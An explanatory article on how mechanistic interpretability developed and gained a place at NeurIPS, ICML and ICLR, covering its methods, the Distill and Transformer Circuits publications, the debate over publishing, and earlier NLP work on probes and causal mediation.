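# How mechanistic interpretability was accepted at mainstream machine learning conferences

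## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what counts as acceptance by a conference?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, and researchers in this field try to work out what those weights compute. The name dates from 2020, when Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, used it in a series of articles on image-recognition networks. Since about 2021 most of the work has concerned language models, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer, and others are curious about how the networks work.

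Mechanistic interpretability developed outside academic conferences and now has a place in them. How large a place depends on which papers count as "mechanistic" and what has to happen at a conference for a field to count as accepted, and neither definition is settled.

### The technical vocabulary

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. For example, a model might receive "A B A" and give "B" the highest score. The letters stand for any tokens, so the same ability lets a model complete a surname when a first name appears for the second time. Experimenters can show from the outputs alone that the model does this reliably. To learn how, they have to look inside the model at its activations. These are lists of numbers, one for each token's position at every layer of the network.

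A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in those activations, often as a direction in the space they span. In the example, the activations at "B" might carry the feature "the token before this one was A". The further they lie along a certain direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a direction as a feature only if it also causally affects the behaviour that goes with the concept. Researchers look for directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it a poor unit of explanation.

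A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. In transformers, the architecture of most current language models, components called attention heads move information from one position to another, and two heads are enough to continue "A B A" with "B". A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "B" receives information about "A". At the final "A", a head in a later layer gives high weight to any position with copied information about the current token. That is the position of "B", so the head raises the score of "B" as the next token. Researchers call the later head an induction head. This pair is enough to produce the behaviour in a small model with two layers of attention heads and nothing else, but the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, as Barez and colleagues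 explain.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains on a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. For example, a researcher could collect the activations at the second position from thousands of three-token sequences and train a probe to predict the first token. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the probe alone cannot show whether the model uses it.

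Activation patching can. The researcher runs the model on "A B A" and records the score of "B", then runs it on "C B A", where there is no earlier "A" and so no repetition to continue. Then comes a third run, again on "A B A", in which the researcher overwrites one internal activation with its value from the "C B A" run. The causal effect of the component S on the input x is

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S overwritten)),

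where f is the model and M is some measure of its output, such as the score of "B" minus the score of a rival token. Suppose that M falls from 4 to 0.5 when the researcher overwrites the early head's output at the second position, and hardly moves for any other head in that layer. The effect of the early head is then 3.5, which is good evidence that the completion depends on it.

Both methods require a guess about where to look or what to look for. A sparse autoencoder requires much less of one. It is a second network, and its task is to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few active features from a long list. An encoder turns the activations h into a longer list z, a decoder D rebuilds h from z, and training minimises

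‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. After training on a large body of text, one entry of z might be active only where the preceding token was "A", even though nobody specified that feature. Someone still has to label it, and the label can be wrong. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features found this way may be illusory or play no causal part, so researchers then have to test them with an intervention such as patching.

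### Four senses of "mechanistic"

Papers are hard to sort into mechanistic and non-mechanistic because researchers use the word "mechanistic" in different senses. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) come from natural language processing (NLP) interpretability, the research tradition in computational linguistics that has studied the insides of language models since about 2016. In *Mechanistic?*, they identify four senses of the word.

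In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms that run from a network's input to its output through its internal representations. The two-head circuit qualifies once patching has confirmed it. A plain probe does not, because it only establishes a correlation, and neither does a test of outputs. Some researchers use a stricter definition that requires the complete causal path from input to output. Even an induction head does not meet this definition, because a complete account would also have to explain how the model detects the repetition and how attending to "B" leads it to predict "B".

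In the broad technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is any research that describes a model's internals, including work with probes. The narrow cultural sense covers all research by the community that formed around the term, whatever methods it uses. Many members of that community came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning, because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. In the broad cultural sense, the phrase has become a name for all interpretability research, especially on language models.

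Saphra and Wiegreffe give an example of the confusion. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, wrote a popular guide to it in 2022. He classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited the technique to a paper by Meng and colleagues on ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model. But he did not count the ROME paper itself as mechanistic interpretability.

Imagine that paper in a conference session with three invented ones, all three about the model that completes "A B A".

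| Paper | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ROME paper, with activation patching | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A computational linguist's probe for the preceding token | no | yes | no | yes |
| A sparse autoencoder study by AI safety fellows, without interventions | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A computational linguist's test of the model's outputs alone | no | no | no | yes |
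| Mechanistic papers in the session | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The count runs from one to four. Worse, the two narrow senses agree on the number and disagree on the paper.

Usage has also changed. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many recent papers apply the term to any inspection of internals, and that NLP researchers adopted the label partly because it attracted students and funders. Barez and colleagues use something close to the narrow technical sense, in which a study must engage with a model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe can meet their test only after someone has used the direction it found to change the model's behaviour. Searching conference titles for "mechanistic interpretability" therefore measures the spread of the label. It misses older papers that did the same work under other names, and some of the growth it shows is relabelling. Below, the term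 without a qualifier means research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, whoever does the research.

### How machine learning research gets published

The most prestigious place to publish a machine learning paper is usually a conference, whereas other sciences prefer journals. The three leading general conferences, all annual, are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The main track is the fully reviewed programme whose papers enter the permanent record. NeurIPS and ICML have separate tracks for position papers, which argue for a view, and NeurIPS also has a track for evaluations and datasets.

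Review in the main track is double-blind, meaning that authors do not learn who the reviewers are and reviewers are not supposed to know who the authors are. According to the main track handbook of NeurIPS (2026), reviewers bid for the papers they would like to judge and write their reviews, the authors reply, reviewers and authors discuss, and an area chair, a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, recommends a decision. Anonymity is far from complete, because both NeurIPS and ICML let authors post a signed version of the paper online beforehand. ICML acknowledges that reviewers may be able to identify authors from online technical reports, asks them not to search for these, and does not treat the existence of such a report as a breach. This matters for mechanistic interpretability because well-known laboratories in the field often put their results on their own websites first.

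Some of the reviews are public on OpenReview, the website these conferences use for reviewing. NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion of every accepted paper, but those of a rejected paper become public only if its authors choose. ICML adopted a similar rule in 2026 and also publishes the version originally submitted, so that readers can compare it with the final one. ICLR has long made the reviews of rejected papers public as well. Because the public record for NeurIPS and ICML mostly covers accepted papers, it is hard to tell how often their reviewers turned mechanistic work down.

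Most accepted papers become posters, which the authors stand beside and explain to visitors. A spotlight is a poster that the organisers have singled out, and an oral is a talk to an audience. Orals are scarce. papers.cool's *ICML.2026*, a third-party index, lists 168. Since 2026, ICML has let authors choose not to attend, in which case the paper appears in the proceedings without a poster or talk. NeurIPS still requires someone to present the paper in person.

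A workshop is a themed meeting, usually a day long, attached to the conference. Outside researchers propose it and, if the conference selects their proposal, run it. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) makes the organisers responsible for the content and the programme. Review is usually lighter than in the main track. Most workshops are non-archival, which means they publish no formal proceedings. Both NeurIPS and ICML let authors submit the same work to the main track later, so a total that combines workshop and main-track papers will count some work twice.

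"Mainstream machine learning conferences" here means NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, but two other outlets also matter. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal that takes submissions all year round. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a widely used review of the field, appeared there. In 2026, NeurIPS has a Journal Track that gives some TMLR papers a poster at the conference, so a paper with a NeurIPS poster may not have passed main-track review. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs a separate family of conferences on language, where a "track" is a subject area within the main programme. ACL has had a track for interpretability and analysis since 2020, and BlackboxNLP, its annual workshop on analysing neural networks for language, began in 2018. A history that covers only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR will therefore begin later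 than the research did.

### A ladder of acceptance

A field's acceptance has to be judged from smaller events, because a conference never votes to accept a field. Roughly from the weakest sign of acceptance to the strongest, these events are isolated papers in the main track, a named subject area, a dedicated workshop, oral presentations and awards, and finally academic posts and research grants. They need not happen in that order.

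An isolated main-track paper shows that a few reviewers and an area chair found that work sound and interesting. They may have read it as a contribution on generalisation or on language, not as part of a field. Rising numbers of papers are stronger evidence that a field is accepted, but only when compared with the growth of the conference. ICML accepted 270 papers in 2015 and 3,260 in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*, so a topic with ten papers in 2015 needed about 120 in 2025 to keep its share. The reviewer pool changes too. ICML requires most submissions to supply one of their authors as a reviewer, and NeurIPS uses reviewers' bids to match them with papers. Once a field's researchers submit many papers, they probably also review a large share of the field's work, so each further acceptance is weaker evidence of what outsiders think.

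When organisers name a subject area, they treat the topic as a regular part of the discipline and give authors a heading to submit under. By this measure, acceptance in 2026 is modest. ICML lists interpretability under "trustworthy machine learning", between fairness and privacy. The topic list in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* has no entry for interpretability, though the list is explicitly incomplete. Neither call names mechanistic interpretability. A general interpretability heading would also cover methods that don't examine a network's internals, so work under it could grow without any growth in mechanistic work.

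A dedicated workshop is a different kind of evidence. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, notes that proposals compete for a limited number of slots, so a selected workshop is one that the conference's workshop chairs preferred to others. Its selection also means that the field can find organisers and speakers. But the field's own members then choose the papers. High attendance and many submissions show that the community is large and active, but main-track reviewers may still be unimpressed by its work.

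Orals and awards come closer to a judgement by the whole discipline, because papers on every topic compete for them. But they are rare. If ICML received 24,371 submissions in 2026, as the same encyclopedia article reports, then its 168 orals amount to about one for every 145 submissions. One or two more interpretability orals in a given year could reflect a single committee's taste, and a prize for one excellent paper does not show that related papers use sound methods. A run of orals and awards over several years and at more than one conference would be stronger evidence of acceptance.

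Academic posts and grants are separate from conferences. A department that hires in a field commits a salary and a supply of students for years. This is a bigger commitment than a favourable review, and it bears most directly on academic legitimacy, meaning whether researchers outside a field treat it as a normal subject. The strength of this evidence depends on where the money comes from. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Those grants pay for research and careers, but the funders already thought the work was important. A grant from a national science agency, or a post won in open competition against candidates from other fields, is better evidence that other people have come to agree.

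## Why did the founding work appear outside the conferences?

The founding work appeared outside the conferences mainly because Olah had already helped to create another place to publish it. The articles in which he introduced the term came out in Distill, an online machine learning journal that he and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, launched in March 2017 in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and others. Olah and Carter thought that existing conferences and journals had no place for some of the best explanatory work in machine learning.

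### A journal for unusual formats

Nielsen (2017), in an announcement titled *Distill*, described an ideal Distill article as one that combined explanation, code, data and interactive graphics so that readers could work directly with a machine learning model. In one example, readers could feed handwriting to a network and watch its activations respond, which is impossible in a PDF. Carter and Olah (2017), in Google's own announcement, also titled *Distill*, complained that without a venue such work did not count among "real academic contributions". The founders added on the journal's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, that authors often had to wrap such work in a "proxy paper" to get any credit.

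Distill's founders gave it peer review, a steering committee and permanent identifiers for its articles so that work in unusual formats would have the status of a journal publication. They reasoned that academic institutions would then reward the author of an interactive article as they would the author of any other paper. Being a journal also meant following the usual rule against publishing the same work twice. According to Distill's submission guide, the editors excluded anything substantially similar to work published elsewhere because they did not want the journal to look like a collection of blog posts accompanying "real" papers. A team with a new result therefore had to choose between Distill and a conference.

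Distill reviewed its articles on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An author put the draft in a repository, and the reviewers filed their comments as "issues". Distill made the repository public when it published the article, so anyone could read the reviews. Readers could also file issues after publication, and if the author did not deal with a serious one, the journal might display it in the article's margin.

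Editing at Distill was unusually heavy. According to *Distill Update 2018* (Distill's editors, 2018), an editor could spend 20 to 80 hours helping an author with a single article, unpaid and on top of a research job, and then had to decide whether to accept it. By August 2018, the journal had over a million readers but had published only 12 papers, which averaged 23 citations each. The editors dropped mentoring from their official policy that year, though they still did a good deal of it in practice.

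### The Circuits thread

The editors also worried in 2018 that their standards led authors to hold back early results. In 2020 they began trying a format that suited such results better, the thread, which collected short, exploratory articles on a narrow topic, with commentary from experts in neighbouring fields and an open Slack channel. Articles in a thread faced a lighter review than the journal's normal one. Earlier authors in the thread decided which articles to add, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed.

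The Circuits thread ran from March 2020 to April 2021 and grew to nine articles. Its organisers planned to work out what each neuron did in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons. They thought the natural unit of publication was a short paper on one circuit or a small family of features. Distill's introduction to the thread acknowledges that such a topic is small and unusual for a machine learning paper.

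The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), presented three claims as speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits that researchers can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Their best-developed example was a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, four of which concern what excites the neurons. Optimising an image to excite one of the neurons produced curves. Photographs that strongly excited it contained curves in that neuron's orientation. It responded to artificial curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers gradually rotated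 a photograph, one neuron stopped responding as the next in the family became active.

The other three arguments come from the weights. The connections from an earlier, cruder curve detector are positive along the shape of a curve and negative or close to zero around it. A reader can see from them that the algorithm checks each point along the curve for a short piece of curve with a matching tangent. As one would expect, later neurons that detect circles and spirals use the curve detectors as input. The researchers also set all the weights by hand to implement this algorithm, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

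This is good evidence about one family of neurons, and the handmade version was a test that could have failed. The evidence for the general claims was weaker. Olah and colleagues based their belief that most neurons are understandable on thousands of hours spent looking at them. They had only "anecdotal" evidence that the same features recur across networks, a couple of low-level features they had noticed in several vision networks. They also described a serious obstacle, which is that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five unrelated meanings each, a researcher has to consider 25 possible connections behind a single weight.

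Olah and colleagues knew that other researchers might dismiss their work as too qualitative. They thought interpretability had no agreed way to judge results, because some people wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. They proposed a standard from natural science instead, under which a claim about a circuit should predict what will change when someone edits the weights. Reviewers at a large conference in 2020 would probably have looked for a benchmark or a user study, and the essay had neither. But Olah and colleagues don't mention being rejected by a conference, and they had little reason to submit to one because Olah was an editor at Distill.

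### Why Olah wanted a new word

The word "mechanistic" comes from a dispute within computer vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that machine learning then focused largely on images. At ICML in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. The main way to interpret an image classifier was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the network's answer. One method is to calculate how much a small change in each pixel would alter the score for "dog". Such a map can show that the network relies on the ears, but not how it recognises an ear or gets from ears to "dog".

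Researchers had also begun to doubt that saliency maps were reliable even for their limited purpose, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven critical papers from 2016 to 2020. They also report that Olah has confirmed more than once that he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to separate circuit analysis from saliency methods. In *Zoom In*, the word "mechanistic" appears in the note on contributors, which dates his first attempts to understand the "mechanistic implementations" of neurons to 2018. The contrast with saliency methods suited computer vision, where circuit analysis was new. It mattered much less once the same people turned to language models, because NLP researchers had borrowed saliency maps only occasionally and mostly used other methods.

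### The editors abandon their theory

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors (2021) announced in the editorial *Distill Hiatus* that the journal would take a year's break and might extend it indefinitely. The journal has not reopened. Olah was one of the four people who drafted the editorial.

After four years, Distill's editors no longer believed the theory on which they had founded the journal. Publication in Distill did not seem to change how seriously most institutions took an unusual article. More liberal institutions already valued good work wherever it appeared, and publication in Distill did not persuade more conservative ones. The editors also no longer thought that the lack of a venue was the main obstacle for authors, because an interactive article takes an enormous amount of work and few people have both the scientific and the design skills for it. These were the impressions of tired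 volunteers, who offered no figures on hiring or promotion, but they had more experience with the journal than anyone else.

Being a journal also created problems. Editors worked closely with authors to support them, then might have to reject their articles. Their help could be extensive enough to count as co-authorship, but an editor who became a co-author could no longer judge the article independently. Few people wanted to write such articles, so many of the authors were editors, which critics took as a sign of corruption. In response, the editors chose not to publish several of their own articles that they thought readers would value. Several volunteers burned out.

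They recommended self-publishing most articles, either on one-off websites or on a server like arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for review. They granted that peer review can catch errors, filter out weak papers, give junior researchers feedback and push rival groups to engage with each other's criticism, but doubted that it did these things well enough to be worthwhile. Most papers interest only a handful of specialists, who are also the people asked to review them. Informal comments from colleagues are often faster and more useful, because colleagues want to help someone they know and don't have to decide whether to accept the paper.

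The editors had also noticed that reviewers put far more effort into papers that seemed to matter to the community, and they suggested concentrating review on important or controversial papers. By that reasoning, the most ambitious papers in mechanistic interpretability needed review more than most.

### Induction heads on a company website

Researchers from the Circuits thread had meanwhile moved to Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, and in December of that year they began publishing on their own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. They explain on its front page that they would previously have submitted to Distill, but made a website because the journal was on hiatus. This is the most direct explanation of their choice of venue. They were following the advice of the Distill editorial, and Olah was involved in both the editorial and the website.

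The site held exercises, software and recorded talks as well as papers. The researchers warned viewers of *Transformer Circuit Videos* that their thinking was rough and that errors were "very possible". The first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analysed very small transformers and introduced the induction head, an attention head that continues "A B A" with "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, March 2022), the best-known early result, made a much larger claim about these heads.

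In-context learning, as they used the term, is a model's ability to predict text better the more of it the model has already processed. They measured it as

ICL = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀,

where Lₙ is the model's average loss, or prediction error, on the nth token. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of this ability in transformers of any size. To do so, the heads would have to match tokens that are merely similar as well as identical ones.

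Some of the evidence was that in-context learning improved during the same period of training in which induction heads formed. In-context learning stayed below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) early in training, jumped to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. The researchers checked for induction heads by showing the models repeated sequences of random tokens. In single-layer models, where the two-head circuit cannot form, they found no induction heads and little in-context learning.

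They also compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the jump. After it, the model was better at completing "Dursleys", which the paragraph repeats several times, but worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, so an induction head would wrongly predict it again.

Two things that happen together may share some other cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An attention head chooses where to look by comparing a vector at the current position with a vector called a key at each position it can look back to. They replaced the key kⱼ at position j with a mixture,

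k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁,

in which training sets the proportion σ(α), a number between 0 and 1. In "A B A", the key at "B" can now carry a trace of the "A" before it, so one head can do the work of two. If induction heads cause the jump, a one-layer model with this change should also acquire in-context learning. It did, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

The most direct test was to remove attention heads from a trained model. In small models with attention layers only, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. Across the whole study the researchers examined 34 models and carried out more than 50,000 such removals, known as ablations. They graded their own evidence like this (MLP layers are the other main component of a transformer):

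| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The claim that attracted attention, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, had the weakest evidence. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training run. They also named a plausible rival explanation. When in-context learning suddenly improves during training, the model may be learning to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms for in-context learning at the same time.

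They published anyway, and wrote that they wanted to establish a norm of reporting indirect evidence even when it is not conclusive. A conference reviewer could reasonably have asked them to claim less, but other researchers took the work seriously without that change. Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024) called the evidence for induction heads robust and set out to study how the heads form and differ from one another, about which relatively little was known.

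### Forums, chat servers and invited meetings

Anthropic's website was the most polished of several outlets. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 most research by the mechanistic interpretability community appeared on blogs, on the chat services Discord and Slack, at invitation-only workshops, or on two linked forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Little of it reached arXiv or an academic venue.

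These readers had been interested from the start. In 2020, a forum post recommended the essay *Zoom In* for its "concrete, testable claims", which people might be able to build a field on. When Anthropic's first paper came out, *Transformer Circuits*, a post on the Alignment Forum, described it as the most exciting progress in interpretability since the Circuits thread. Researchers could discuss their work there with people who shared these concerns, without waiting for a conference's decision.

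Many NLP researchers did not know that a second community studying language models was growing outside the usual channels. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that members of this community may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

### The argument over publishing at all

By 2023 some people on the forums doubted that this research should be public. In April, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) asked whether its findings could advance AI capabilities faster than alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Hobbhahn and Chan worried that anyone who understands a system better can also improve it more easily. They conceded that past progress in capabilities had come mostly from high-level insights and trial and error, and that work on interpreting particular networks had contributed very little.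 But this did not reassure them, because if the tools become useful for safety and for capabilities at the same rate, their small effect on capabilities so far may only mean that they are not yet good enough for either.

Saphra and Wiegreffe overstate this post's position when they cite it as an example of advocacy against publication. Hobbhahn and Chan thought mechanistic interpretability particularly suitable for academic venues, because it is less speculative than other safety research and overlaps with established fields. They wanted researchers to widely publish work that had little potential to advance capabilities, and to show riskier findings to a few trusted people and organisations first. They also expected a few publication decisions to matter far more than the rest, so five harmless publications would not be evidence that a major one was safe.

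The people whose opinions they collected disagreed much more sharply. Nate Soares, who has long argued that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, wanted a large community that would share its results internally but not with the rest of the world. In his own forum post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he claimed only that there are reasons to keep even interpretability research private, and that these might or might not outweigh the reasons to publish. Neel Nanda wanted a large, thriving field with significant effort from academia, and accepted that this would bring in people excited about capabilities. He thought that most research too harmful to publish was not worth doing, and that newcomers worried far too much about publishing something harmful.

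In the comments, one reader with students at the University of Melbourne favoured recruiting academics aggressively, arguing that they would publish something anyway and that interpretability was better than capabilities. Another admired Anthropic's work on transformers but thought publishing it was harmful, since it could also inspire people to design better architectures. A third thought interpretability researchers put too few papers into conferences.

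The two sides disagree about whether anyone can learn enough about a network to make it safe without also learning how to make it more powerful. One commenter thought this was impossible and compared the attempt to separating the physics of reactors from the physics of bombs. Another replied that improving performance is hard even for the many people who are trying, so others will rarely do it by accident.

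There was little evidence to decide between them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, says that sustained study of attention mechanisms has led to fundamental improvements in models. The essay offers this as a point in favour of interpretability, though it is also an example for the worried side. But much of that study may have been informal, unlike the structured analysis typical of interpretability research.

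The founding work appeared between 2020 and 2022 on websites that anyone could read, so fear of advancing AI capabilities does not explain its absence from the conferences. That fear may have kept some later research private, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

### What self-publication gained and what it cost

Researchers who published their own work could present an open-ended argument, such as the one about induction heads, at whatever length it needed, with interactive figures, and release it when it was ready. They could also share results too small for a paper. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), for example, the team asked readers to treat its notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and said that it would probably never write papers about some of them. Self-published work could also reach researchers outside the AI safety community. Hobbhahn and Chan mention that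 Nanda's research on how a small network suddenly learns to generalise circulated widely among academic interpretability researchers after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

One loss was a neutral place to publish, since Distill had belonged to no single laboratory. Its founders had warned that when work appears on an organisation's own site, the organisation tends to get the credit and outside collaborators get less of it. Distill's editors thought a one-off website could solve this problem, but a site run by Anthropic's own team still belonged to one laboratory.

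The loss of independent review was more serious. Distill normally used outside reviewers and published their reviews. A laboratory that publishes on its own website chooses whom to consult and decides when a paper is good enough. Colleagues may well give quicker and more constructive comments, but they are likely to share the authors' assumptions and to have read the same papers. A reviewer from computational linguistics might have asked how a new method differed from one that NLP researchers already used.

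Publishing outside the conferences also hurt some researchers more than others. Anthropic's researchers had salaries and a large audience whether or not a conference accepted their papers. A student who wrote a good forum post had readers, but a conservative admissions or hiring committee would not count the post as a publication. Distill had set out to solve this problem. Members of the community began to submit to the main conferences in earnest around 2023.

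## Which of its methods did language researchers already have?

By 2023, NLP researchers had been using most of the methods of mechanistic interpretability for years. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report in *Unboxing the Black Box* that many of them accused mechanistic interpretability researchers of "rediscovering" existing techniques. The accusation is fair for some methods, but not for circuits, which came from computer vision, or for the discovery that attention heads work together in pairs.

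### Probes

Probes are the clearest example of a method that language researchers already had. By 2015, researchers were training linear classifiers to extract properties such as tense and grammatical number from word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older systems used to represent words. In 2016, two groups in NLP and one in computer vision independently trained such classifiers on the intermediate layers of deep networks, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) recount in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

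By 2019, NLP researchers had reported high probe accuracies for many linguistic properties. Hewitt and Liang doubted that these accuracies showed that the models' representations encoded those properties. A powerful enough probe can learn almost any labelling if it has enough training data, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned during training.

They measured this with a control task. In the real task, the probe receives the activations for each word in a sentence and predicts the word's part of speech, one of 45 tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then defined

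selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A good probe should do well on the real task and badly on the control. These are their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
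| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was the most accurate by a tenth of a point, but it learned nearly all the meaningless labels too, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, in which the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same type of probe scored 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on random rules. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help, but making the hidden layer much smaller did.

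Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), as earlier studies had also found, but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. The probe was much less selective on a network with an untrained contextual layer (20.6), though its accuracy there was still 96.3%. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

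EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, named Hewitt and Liang's paper a runner-up for its best paper award, but other NLP researchers soon criticised the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task. Pure memorisation is the best way to solve such a task, which may look nothing like language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which requires no tuning of the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from a prompt scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although other experiments in the paper had indicated the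 opposite. One explanation is that activations contain the identity of each word, which can help a probe predict random labels too.

Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines them with activation patching. Its probes predict whether patching in a given internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

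Mechanistic interpretability researchers have applied probes to newer models with little change to the method, often looking for a single direction that represents a concept. Treating concepts as directions also has a precedent in NLP, where word2vec, a system for learning word vectors, made arithmetic with such vectors popular in 2013. Saphra and Wiegreffe see word2vec's influence in steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

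### Causal interventions

Even a highly selective probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe finds. NLP researchers had made this point by 2019, and some had already begun changing activations to test whether models used such information. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to adjust the internal states of a recurrent language model, which then made fewer mistakes in matching verbs to their subjects.

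Two papers from April 2020, a month after *Zoom In*, are the main precedents for activation patching. The fuller one, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, studies gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They borrowed their method from the statistics of medical trials. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug then affects the outcome both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or attention head as the intermediate step, like the aspirin in this example.

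In their worked example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. They measured bias as the ratio of the two,

y = 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14,

where 1 would mean no bias. After they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so the ratio rose to about 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in the ratio,

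13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

To find how much of this effect passes through a neuron z, they kept the prompt about the nurse and overwrote only z with its value from the prompt about the man. The indirect effect is

y(nurse prompt, with z from the man prompt) / y(nurse prompt) − 1,

averaged over many prompts. Except that it uses a ratio where later researchers often use a difference, this is activation patching. For the direct effect, they did the reverse, changing the word but holding z at its original value.

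The 2,873 prompts combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. In the small version of GPT-2, the average total effect was about 112, compared with 0.12 for the same network with random weights, so the bias came from training. About 4% of the neurons were enough to reproduce the full effect, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the two possible continuations are "was caring", which fits the stereotype of the nurse, and "was screaming", which would describe the farmer. They changed "she" to "he", recorded each head's attention pattern, and used those patterns when running the model on the original sentence. Replacing the patterns in ten of the model's 144 heads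 reproduced the effect of replacing them in all 144. The first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network.

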